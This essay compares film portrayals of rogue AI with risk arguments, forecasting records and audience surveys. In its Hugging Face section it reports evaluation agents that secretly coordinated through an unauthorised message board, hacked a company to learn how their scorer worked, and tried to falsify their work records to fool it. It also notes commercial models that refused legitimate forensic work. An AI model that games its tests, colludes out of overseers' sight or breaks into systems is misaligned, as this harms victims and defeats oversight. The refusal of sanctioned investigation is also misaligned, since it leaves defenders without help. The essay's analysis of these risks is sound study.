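Hatred is useful in a film because it needs no explanation and gives the villain a reason to chase the hero. Serious writers on AI risk mostly reject it as the source of the danger. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, concluded that the danger comes from indifference, and that it is an anthropomorphic fantasy to imagine machines spontaneously developing human hostility. Stephen Hawking gave the example of an engineer who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill. The engineer doesn't hate ants, but didn't consider them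 when planning the dam.

The difference can be written as a single number. Suppose a machine scores each plan by

Score = *T* + *w* × *H*

where *T* is progress on its task and *H* is the change in people's wellbeing. A machine with a positive *w* cares about people to some extent, one with a *w* of zero is indifferent, and one with a negative *w* is hostile. Suppose it has three plans:

| Plan | *T* | *H* | Indifferent (*w* = 0) | Hostile (*w* = −1) | Slightly caring (*w* = 0.1) |
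|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Reckless | 11 | −100 | **11** | 111 | 1 |
| Hunt people down | 0 | −200 | 0 | **200** | −20 |

The indifferent machine does 100 units of damage to gain a single point. It never hunts anybody, because hunting does nothing for its task.

The two kinds of machine also need different remedies. A penalty of 2 for recklessness is enough to make the indifferent machine careful, and so is any *w* above 0.01. The hostile machine would switch from hunting people to the careful plan only if hunting carried a penalty of more than 190, and it would need another large penalty to keep it from the reckless plan. A viewer who expects hatred may therefore think the problem is harder than it is. But an indifferent machine can also be hard to correct. If the reckless plan scored 1,000 on the task, a penalty of 2 would not change the machine's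 choice.

Skynet could launch its first strike without hatred. In *Terminator 2* it fires its missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counter-attack to kill its enemies at home. A defence computer can't defend anything once it is off, so Skynet could be reasoning instrumentally, like the coffee robot, but with nuclear weapons. The films never show it trying to achieve anything except the war, so hatred is the natural explanation. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines do have a use for people, as batteries, but people need more energy in food than they give back. Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, complains about this in NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*.

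The argument from indifference has one important exception, autonomous weapons, whose builders deliberately include harm to certain people in the objective. Such a weapon has a negative *w* for its targets without feeling anything about them, and it can kill the wrong people if it misidentifies them.

### Awakening, and whether consciousness matters

An awakening gives a plot its turning point. Before 2:14 a.m. Skynet is equipment, and afterwards it is a character.

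"Self-aware" can mean that a machine is conscious, so that it has experiences, or that it has accurate information about itself, such as that it is a program and that the people in the room can switch it off. Of these, only the second is a premise of the shutdown argument. A system can acquire this information gradually or read it in an email, as the models in the blackmail tests did.

Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that consciousness makes no difference to the danger. Suppose an expert examines a program and predicts that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, much as a chess program forms a plan that beats its opponent. Learning that the program will also be conscious would not change the prediction, because the expert based it on what the code does. Russell concludes that competence is what matters, and that Hollywood plots about machines that wake up and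 hate people miss the point.

Suppose two machines have the job of keeping missiles ready to launch, and only one is conscious. If they run identical programs on identical inputs, they score every plan the same and make the same choice, regardless of what the conscious one feels. A critic could reply that a conscious machine might not run the same program, because a machine that can suffer might recognise suffering in others and hesitate. In the table above, sympathy of just over 0.01 would be enough to change its choice.

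That is possible, but the sympathy would then have changed what the machine is optimising, and an unconscious machine with the same term in its objective would hesitate too. Feelings could also make matters worse, since a machine that dreaded disconnection would resist it even when a replacement was ready to finish the work. Some humans manipulate markets despite being conscious. Consciousness might come with a better objective or a worse one, so engineers would have to examine the objective either way. Some philosophers think that certain abilities are impossible without experience. If they are right, consciousness would be a sign of what a machine can do, but the danger would still come from the abilities.

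Consciousness would matter a great deal for another reason. Switching off a machine that can suffer might wrong it, and people who believed this would be slower to do it. In *Ex Machina*, Caleb helps Ava escape the house because he believes she has feelings.

### Bodies

Films give machines bodies so that actors can play them and so that they can chase people, which a program on a server can't do. In *The Terminator*, the body also has a purpose in the plot, as Skynet covers its robots in living flesh so that they can get close to people. Audiences remember Arnold Schwarzenegger and a metal skull, though Skynet, the computer network, is what destroyed civilisation.

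Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed count in *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* They examined 134 films and series and picked out 108 fictional robots, counting any artificial entity that senses and acts through technology, including bodiless systems such as HAL. Of these, 74 were humanoid, and 68 of those could deal with people at an almost human level.

*Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes these films as the most highly rated science fiction on the film site IMDb, but the team chose them mainly by current popularity and required only a score above 5 out of 10. Nearly all the films are in English, most come from the United States or Western Europe, and Japanese animation is almost absent. The *Terminator* series supplies six of the 108 entries. The totals therefore describe recent popular Western cinema, which is probably what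 most Western audiences have seen.

More surprisingly, Saffari and colleagues also found that 49 of the 59 robots in servant or assistant roles were loyal to their owners. Altmeyer and colleagues cite this research for a common plot in which self-aware machines threaten humanity. Saffari and colleagues do describe that theme, but their figures suggest that faithful servants like R2-D2 are at least as typical as threatening machines like the Terminator. The more consistent distortion is that good and bad robots alike resemble people. *Fiction meets fact*, a later review of films and series, also found that science fiction often gives robots and AI humanlike emotions and intentions.

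A machine can pose this risk without a body. It needs some way to affect the world, but an account with the right permissions is enough.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, software agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could hack. It let three outside researchers study the records on its premises for six days. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both safety organisations. Most of what follows comes from their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

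OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the permitted flaw, which nobody had intended. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them discovered that it could leave messages for the others in a software store they all used, and it asked for help.

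About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the paper that describes ExploitGym had led them to believe that an automatic scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the permitted flaw. They spent the next few days trying to get round this check. Some hoped that private data at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack, and about 700 took part in all. They gained deep access to the company's systems and copied private records.

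As the investigators understand it, OpenAI wasn't using the check. The agents could have handed in their flags on the first night and received full marks.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise, and a combination of these warnings revealed the intrusion. The company then used other AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It shut the intruders out on 13 July. When it published its account three days later, it still did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings on the same day in August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

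The attack was in some ways the reverse of the plot of *Terminator 2*, although one reader commented under the company's announcement that it was literally that plot. The investigators found no sign of hatred. The agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, which makes the attack a very large case of reward hacking. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help one another. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that their training had included some cooperation with other agents. The agents tried hard to falsify the records of their actions to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the full report, adds that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

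Unlike Skynet, which fights to survive, several agents agreed to end their own runs, or to risk ruining their own tasks, so that others could learn about the scorer. One reasoned that its prospects were already close to nothing and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that cares about passing a test has little reason to keep running once it expects to fail.

When agents discovered the message board, some wrote "OH MY GOD!" or similar in their reasoning. A film would present this as the moment they awakened. But the words are not much evidence of excitement, because a model trained on human writing would have learned them whether or not it felt anything.

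These findings have limits. The records were over a thousand very long transcripts, most with small parts missing. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. The investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

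### One villain and one off switch

A story is easier to follow when the hero faces one opponent with one plan and can win by destroying one thing. The attack on Hugging Face had no such opponent. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, but it was not a leader of the break-in, which had several coordinators. Agents invented rules for claiming a job or vetoing another agent's, then argued when others ignored those rules. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead.

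The agents were less independent than 700 people would be, because nearly all of them were copies of one model, and an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade the next. Of the 533 already on the message board well before the attack, over 90% joined in. A group of human contractors would probably have included more who refused, or at least somebody who told the client. In this respect the single villain is a reasonable picture, provided that the audience imagines one set of habits shared by many agents.

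The off switch is also partly realistic, and machines that people can still switch off are much less dangerous than Skynet. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face then cancelled the stolen credentials, and the attack on it was over.

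But clearing up an earlier message board had not stopped the agents for long. On 4 July OpenAI's agents put so much traffic through the software store that it failed. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of tests, fixed a weakness and, on 6 July, moved to a fresh copy of the store, which wiped out the earlier messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were sending messages again, since the fresh copy still let them reach one another. Researchers at OpenAI also told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

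A film can end when the machine stops, but a developer who starts another copy with the same tendencies should expect the same trouble. The *Terminator* series itself dropped the idea that the machine could simply be switched off. In the second film, the heroes destroy the research that would have led to Skynet, but the third, from 2003, reveals that Skynet is software spread across ordinary computers around the world, with no core to destroy. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

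The switch is also useless to anyone who doesn't know where it is. Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but it did not know which other company's computers they were running on.

### Two complaints about the films

Critics of the AI industry complain that films like these make exaggerated claims believable. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is among the best known. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments and warned of "ever more powerful digital minds". Bender and three co-authors answered that such language exaggerates what the systems can do and distracts from harms that companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data.

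Altmeyer and colleagues argue that people tend to see minds in things that behave a little like people, and that decades of humanlike robots on screen have encouraged the habit among researchers as well as the public. To show how easily it misleads, they trained a simple statistical tool to predict price inflation from the internal activity of a language model that had learned to classify statements by the American central bank. The tool worked moderately well, but this was weak evidence that the model understood the economy. When given invented sentences about growing and shrinking numbers of birds, the tool predicted higher inflation when there were more birds.

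They also cite a 2020 study by Neri and Cozman of how opinions about AI risk spread on social media. Hawking's warnings in 2014 set off a wave of sharing, but real harms, such as the death of a driver whose Tesla was on autopilot, did not. The study is about the influence of famous people, not films, and it predates ChatGPT. The bird experiment used one small model, so it doesn't settle what larger ones understand. The safety argument doesn't depend on models understanding anything deeply, as long as they can carry out a plan.

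The Hugging Face case is the best evidence for Bender's side. OpenAI designed the test, gave the agents a way to reach one another, and included tasks that none of them could do honestly. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model involved, to measure its hacking ability. Calling this a "rogue AI attack", as Forlini's headline does, leaves out OpenAI's role and makes the agents sound like the only ones responsible. In the same way, *Terminator* viewers rarely ask who commissioned Skynet.

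Safety researchers make nearly the opposite complaint, that the films lead people to dismiss a serious risk. Eden describes newspaper articles that mock the subject beneath a picture of the Terminator, and critics who think they have refuted the research by refuting a film's plot. Some critics attribute these plots to writers who had carefully rejected them. He makes exceptions for *2001* and *Ex Machina*, which he considers subtler.

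The films can also set the bar for alarm too high. In the NPR discussion, Brumfiel describes the Hugging Face attack as science fiction coming to life, but rightly adds that he doesn't know that the world is headed for the *Terminator* scenario just yet. Many serious accidents would fall short of a nuclear war against humanity, and people who wait for that scenario before worrying will not be worried by any of them. One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and suggested that it might be the last.

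The two complaints are compatible, because a film can exaggerate how much of a mind a machine has and also make the danger look ridiculous. Both groups would be happy if newspapers stopped using the skull, but they disagree about what should replace it. Bender wants attention on the companies and their present conduct, while Eden wants it on what later systems might do. The attack on Hugging Face is relevant to both.

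### What the films leave out

*Terminator 2* contains a much better account of the risk than the one it is famous for, but it lasts only a few sentences because the full story would be too slow for the film. The Terminator explains that the company Cyberdyne will become the largest supplier of military computers. Bombers fitted with its systems will fly without crews and with a perfect record. The government will then fund Skynet and remove human decisions from strategic defence. People hand over control because the systems sell well and perform well for years, and nobody needs to be foolish or wicked for this to happen.

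Real companies face the first of these pressures every day. Altmeyer and colleagues describe a growing urgency to beat competitors as fast as possible, and a firm that stops to investigate a fault may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after it began investigating the failure of its software store. The investigators' agreed scope did not include whether competition hurried that decision.

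Dull failures are just as hard to film, but they are where ordinary care might have prevented harm. The skilled agents at Hugging Face also benefited from working passwords that somebody had left exposed on the internet, a store that did not keep its users apart, and a test that contained broken questions. Knight Capital lost its $460 million after 97 emails that nobody treated as warnings.

Gradual dependence is the hardest to notice, because each step makes sense. Hugging Face needed AI to spot the attack and to analyse it in hours instead of days. When it tried leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use a model it could run itself. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5%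 of the agents involved. It made errors they took some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

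## Whether a story can count as evidence for or against a risk

People use the same films to argue that AI will turn on humanity and that it won't. Someone who takes the films as a warning reasons like this:

1. In *The Terminator*, a defence computer turns on the people who built it.
2. What happens in a film shows what is likely to happen in reality.
3. So a real defence computer is likely to turn on the people who build it.

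A sceptic reasons like this:

1. A computer that turns on its builders is the plot of *The Terminator*.
2. What happens in a film does not happen in reality.
3. So no real computer will turn on its builders.

Hardly anyone would defend either version of step 2 aloud, but people rely on both. Opponents of vaccination cited the film *I Am Legend* as a reason for their distrust. They misremembered the plot, in which an engineered measles virus, not a vaccine, destroys civilisation. According to the wiki article *Appeal to fiction*, the film's screenwriter, Akiva Goldsman, replied, "It's a movie. I made it up." The sceptic is also wrong to dismiss something because it appears in fiction. Film characters flew to the Moon decades before astronauts did, and the Bank of England now warns about trading programs that behave like the one in *The Fear Index*.

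Both arguments draw a conclusion about computers from what a scriptwriter chose to write. That choice is evidence about computers only if the scriptwriter would have been less likely to make it in a world where computers were safe. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

Odds after the story = odds before × P(story | danger is real) / P(story | danger is not real)

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Films about killer machines sell tickets whether or not it is, so suppose a studio has a 90% chance of making one if the danger is real and an 88% chance if it isn't. Seeing the film should then raise their estimate from 10% to about 10.2%.

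The ratio can be larger when the author knows the subject. According to an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, fiction is evidence that its author saw reason to represent events in a certain way. A thriller by someone who had spent years building missile-control systems might therefore deserve some attention. But the evidence would be the author's experience, and an interview would probably be a better way to get it.

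A better argument for the sceptic is that people fear AI only because they have seen these films. If that is true of someone, their fear is little evidence of danger. But the danger is no less likely than if nobody had made the films. Norbert Wiener took his examples from fairy tales, but a reader can check his reasoning about the bottle factory without believing in magic.

### Generalising from fictional evidence

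Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the mistake of treating a story as data in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complains that when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first respond by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

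People who cite films such as *The Terminator* as evidence about AI know they are fiction, but Yudkowsky thinks they treat them as history from somewhere else. They ask whether building a very clever AI didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as they might ask what happened to an Italian city-state in the fourteenth century.

Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology in the book but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about hardware that had never existed. They could conclude only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons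 that might or might not include Vinge's own best forecast.

Storytellers need events that are fun to watch, so their choices are a poor guide to what is likely. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than a war that human heroes win against robots, though it would be dull to watch.

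A storyteller also has to pick one outcome at every point, while a forecaster can spread probability over several. Yudkowsky parodies a story told in probabilities, with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%, and something else with 5%.

His most technical argument concerns how much evidence it takes to single out one future. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Starting from 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures, 98 bits would narrow them down to four, and two more would leave one. Somebody who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has put that film among the last four candidates without any of the 98 bits. Debating it carefully from there cannot make up for the missing work. Journalists did something similar when they asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or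 like Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*

In the essay, Yudkowsky supports his worry about films with research on priming, which seemed to show that glimpsing a single word could strongly affect people's estimates, but several well-known priming experiments have since failed when other researchers repeated them. Readers have also made the same criticism of him, because he often presents his arguments as fictional dialogues in which he writes both speakers and decides which one loses.

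### Vivid examples and added detail

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. This shortcut, called the *availability heuristic*, helps explain why films influence people's sense of risk. It often works, since common things do tend to come to mind. But a film can make an event easy to picture without making it more common. Most people can picture Skynet's robots far more easily than the ignored emails at Knight Capital.

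The *conjunction effect* concerns detail. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked people which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any two events,

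P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, while others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group gave higher estimates. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made for a better story.

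Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, objected that people may understand "probable" in the Linda question to mean something like "plausible". Fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. But few viewers think about 100 possible futures after watching a film, so they are unlikely to correct the mistake on their own.

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely, and the effect is easy to calculate. Below is a simplified *Terminator* in five steps. Each step has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have, which is far too high but keeps the calculation simple.

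| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| A government builds a computer to run its defences | 80% |
| It gives the computer control of nuclear missiles | 64% |
| The computer acquires a goal that it can't achieve once it is off | 51% |
| Its operators try to switch it off | 41% |
| It launches the missiles to stop them | 33% |

Each step is likely, but the whole story will probably not happen. If the scriptwriter adds that the attack comes on 29 August, and every day of the year is equally likely, the chance falls below 0.1%. Yet the date makes the scene feel more like a report of a real event.

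The sceptic's argument is partly right for the same reason. Film plots are detailed, so most of them never happen, and an equally detailed plot that nobody filmed would be just as unlikely.

But the same arithmetic doesn't show that the general danger is small, because it could arise in many other ways. Suppose there are 20 independent ways for an AI system to cause a disaster, each with a 3% chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Proving that the *Terminator* version is impossible removes one of the 20 and lowers the total to about 44%.

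A sceptic can also make almost anything look impossible by splitting it into enough steps. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the chance of all ten happening is only 11%. However, a government careless enough to skip one safeguard will probably skip the next, so the later steps may be much more likely once the first has happened. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other nine then has a 95% chance, the chance of all ten is about 50%.

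### Stories as thought experiments

Philosophers and physicists often learn from invented situations. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair is also heavier than either stone, so it should fall faster than both. This contradiction shows, without an experiment, that the theory has a problem.

Catherine Elgin (1993), in *Understanding*, called thought experiments scientific fictions and literary fictions aesthetic thought experiments. She developed the idea in 2014. A laboratory experiment isolates one factor and holds the rest fixed. A thought experiment does this in the imagination, by fixing some conditions, describing the features that matter and working out what follows. For Elgin, a novel is a longer thought experiment. It arranges events so that they can show a pattern in human life,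 much as a swatch shows the pattern of a cloth.

Borstner and Todorović (2025), in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, think that the comparison between novels and experiments fails in an important way, because experiments work by removing distractions and novels are full of them. Even bare thought experiments are vulnerable, since studies have found that people's moral judgements change with details such as the nationality of the person sacrificed to save others, and that training in philosophy does not make people immune to a question's wording. A novel adds sympathetic characters, symbols and subplots. Borstner and Todorović accept that a careful reader can find a thought experiment inside a story, such as Ursula Le Guin's *The Matter of Seggri*, about a society with sixteen women for every man. But they want the reader to take the thought experiment out of the story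 and test it without the irrelevant details.

*The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* (2015) argues the opposite, that emotion and seemingly irrelevant detail help readers appraise the consequences of an idea. This is partly right, because a bare statement that a computer controls the missiles leaves out the tired officers, the budget meetings and the rivals who are building one too, any of which might matter. Such details can help a reader notice a consequence, but they don't help the reader judge how likely it is.

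Fisher argues in *In defence of fictional examples* that a made-up case can show that something happens in the real world, provided that the author keeps to real conditions. The philosopher Miranda Fricker used *To Kill a Mockingbird* to show how prejudice stops people from believing a truthful witness. The racism that decides the novel's invented trial was real. Fisher contrasts this with the Ticking Bomb, a thought experiment in which torturing a suspect is the only way to find a bomb in time. It assumes that torture produces the truth, but real victims often say anything to make it stop.

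A reader can check a story about AI in the same way, by listing its assumptions. *The Matrix* fails this check early because its machines use humans as batteries. The film also shows that an impossible plot can seem possible for two hours.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the machine's makers assume that a computer built to prevent war can only make the world safer. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute a claim that allows no exceptions, and the film supplies one, since a machine could prevent war by taking over every government. The film also exposes the makers' unstated assumption that they would still be in charge once there was peace. It suggests questions to ask about a real system, such as who could disconnect it and whether its objective gives it a reason to stop them.

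The film can't show how often such machines would behave like Colossus, because its writers invented one machine and decided what it did. To measure that frequency, someone has to run real systems many times and count, as METR did with o3's cheating.

Sorensen describes a harsher view, that thought experiments can help people discover ideas, as a dream might, but can never justify them. He rejects it because scientists have accepted some thought experiments as proof. Galileo's stones are a good example, but they prove only that a theory is self-contradictory. Predicting how governments and companies will treat a new machine requires a different kind of evidence.

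### The record of three science-fiction writers

Good science-fiction writers may understand technology well enough for their opinions to deserve weight anyway. We can test this, because many of them also made predictions outside their stories.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He explained on his blog, Cold Takes, that he wanted people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, had probably thought about them carefully, and were not famous merely for having been right, since a list of people known for correct predictions would leave out everyone who guessed wrong. The three writers were famous for their fiction, so their record as forecasters had less influence on whether they were chosen.

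Arb's researchers collected predictions from the writers' nonfiction and judged whether each had come true. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, sums up the result as "weren't great, but weren't terrible either" and suggests that futurism may work fine.

This is mildly encouraging for people who try to predict technology, but it has very little bearing on plots. Asimov said he had no gift for prophecy. In his short story "Everest", he predicted that nobody would climb the mountain. According to the Big Issue, the story came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top. Arb left predictions like this one out of its scoring because they belong to stories. In 1964, Clarke suggested on BBC television that surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on patients in New Zealand. That is a different kind of statement, because he told the interviewer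 he was perfectly serious.

The scoring has other limits. It covers only three writers, and many of their predictions were vague enough for reasonable people to mark them differently. Arb's scorer marked a 1949 prediction by Heinlein as wrong, assuming he meant space travel for large numbers of people, but a critic read it more modestly. A hit rate also depends on how bold the predictions are. Ten predictions with a 95% chance each will typically produce nine or ten hits, while ten with a 20% chance will produce about two. The bolder set may still be more useful if everybody else gave those predictions a 2% chance.

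Karnofsky has pointed out that much more work has gone into modern AI forecasts than went into these writers' predictions, including surveys of hundreds of researchers and long technical reports. Some forecasters also practise giving probabilities and checking how often they are right. The extra work should make forecasts more accurate, though Arb's results can't show by how much.

### AI 2027, a story that its authors can mark

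In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group, published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. In 2021 he had written another scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that somebody who missed the date might take the earlier scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Another member of the team, Eli Lifland, has one of the best records in competitive forecasting.

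*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models become good enough to take over its programming and then its research. This leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in 2027. In one of two endings, a misaligned AI kills humanity. *AI 2027* presents the scenario as a highly uncertain best guess based on trends, war games and expert advice.

The plot would suit a film, but it comes with figures. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared them with what had happened:

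| *AI 2027*'s picture of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| Leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Zero to two months |

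To combine such results, the team estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. It put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but the team preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power. It judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, but admitted that some of these had been easy, including one that was already true at publication.

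A correct prediction counts for more when other informed people expected something else. Forecasters in a separate survey about AI in 2025 were also too optimistic about SWE-bench, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the real figure was 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, whereas *AI 2027* was nearly right about the leading company's revenue.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded their team's predictions again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They had removed some old predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, so the changed list may explain part of the rise from the earlier estimate. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, though they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of it. In the scenario, the Chinese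 government also brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, which did not seem to have happened.

A date isn't enough to make a story a forecast. *Terminator 2* gives a date for its war, but nobody asked its director, James Cameron, to explain when that date passed peacefully, because he had never claimed the war would happen. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did stand behind their figures, so a missed one is a reason for them to change their minds. By the end of 2025, they expected slower progress than they had at publication. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his middle estimate for the automation of programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

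Those dates are later than the one in the story, as they already were at publication. Lifland's middle estimate then for an AI that could outperform the best programmers was 2030, while the scenario has it in March 2027. The team has explained that 2027 was its most likely year. If 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 85% chance that it is wrong. *AI 2027* shares a fault with the films here, because a story needs one year and a reader who remembers the title will probably remember that year as the prediction.

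Anyone who measures the pace also assumes that events are following the scenario's route and can differ only in speed. If rival companies stay level with one another and China never merges its projects, events may be heading towards a different outcome, and no percentage would show it. The people who wrote the scenario also decide whether things are "roughly on track".

A scenario's ending is the hardest part to grade. A reader of the February grading on LessWrong objected that revenue and test scores are graded carefully, while claims about alignment can't be graded until something goes seriously wrong. OpenAI's revenue is some evidence of how soon very capable systems might arrive, but not of what goals they would have. A scenario could therefore be right about every figure up to 2027 and still be wrong about whether anyone dies.

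## What surveys and experiments show about fiction and public attitudes

Audiences may treat stories as evidence about AI even if they shouldn't. But the claim that films have frightened the public depends on three points. People who watch films about rogue AI must think differently about AI from people who don't, and the films must cause that difference. The difference must also be in what people believe about the risk, such as how likely a disaster is, because a film could instead leave viewers with only a vague dislike of AI. Researchers have studied the first point a good deal, the second rarely and the third hardly at all.

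### Two ways a film could change a belief

*Cultivation* is the theory that long exposure to a kind of programme shifts viewers' beliefs about the world towards what it shows. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, developed it in the 1970s from studies of television violence, which found that heavy viewers tended to overestimate their own chances of meeting violence. Later researchers applied the theory to single genres, including science fiction. No single film matters much on this theory, but somebody who has seen forty films in which computers turn on people may come to feel that computers do this, even without remembering any of the plots. The effect is usually small. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan combined five decades of cultivation research in 2021 and found an average correlation of about 0.1, which means that viewing accounts for about 1% of the differences between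 people's beliefs.

*Narrative transportation*, or absorption in a story, can work within a single film. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a child at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the closer their beliefs afterwards were to those the story implied. Telling them the story was fiction made little difference. The usual explanation is that absorbed people argue less with what they read or watch.

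In February 2024, researchers looked for both effects among 1,015 American adults. They asked about two technologies that don't exist: copying a human mind into a computer and terraforming (making another planet habitable). People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of both, after the researchers allowed for age, education, politics and other differences. Each step up a four-step viewing scale was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind copying and 0.16 points more for terraforming, on a scale from 0 to 4. Absorption accounted for nearly all of this association for terraforming, but almost none of it for mind copying.

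The direction of the result is surprising because many stories about mind copying are grim. In one episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a man keeps copied minds as prisoners and servants. But the survey did not ask about AI, and its measure of absorption is flawed. People who rarely watched science fiction automatically scored zero, the same as people who watched it often and felt nothing, so the measure partly double-counts viewing.

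### Do viewers fear AI more?

The clearest evidence linking science fiction to fear of AI comes from Liang and Lee's 2015 survey of a representative sample of 1,541 Americans. About 26% of adults reported a moderate or high fear of autonomous robots and AI. People who watched more science fiction reported more fear, and this moderately strong link remained after Liang and Lee allowed for demographic differences. Pintér (2026) summarises these results in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and attitudes to AI.

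For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in 2020, chosen to match the population in age, education and gender. About 19% thought AI could take over the world, while 51% thought it could replace human jobs. The 560 people who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than the others to believe in a takeover. They were more likely to believe AI could replace jobs, but so were people who got their information from the news, by about the same amount.

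Nader and colleagues also asked whether entertainment represents AI realistically. These percentages come from the counts in their paper:

| Belief | People who found screen AI realistic | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |
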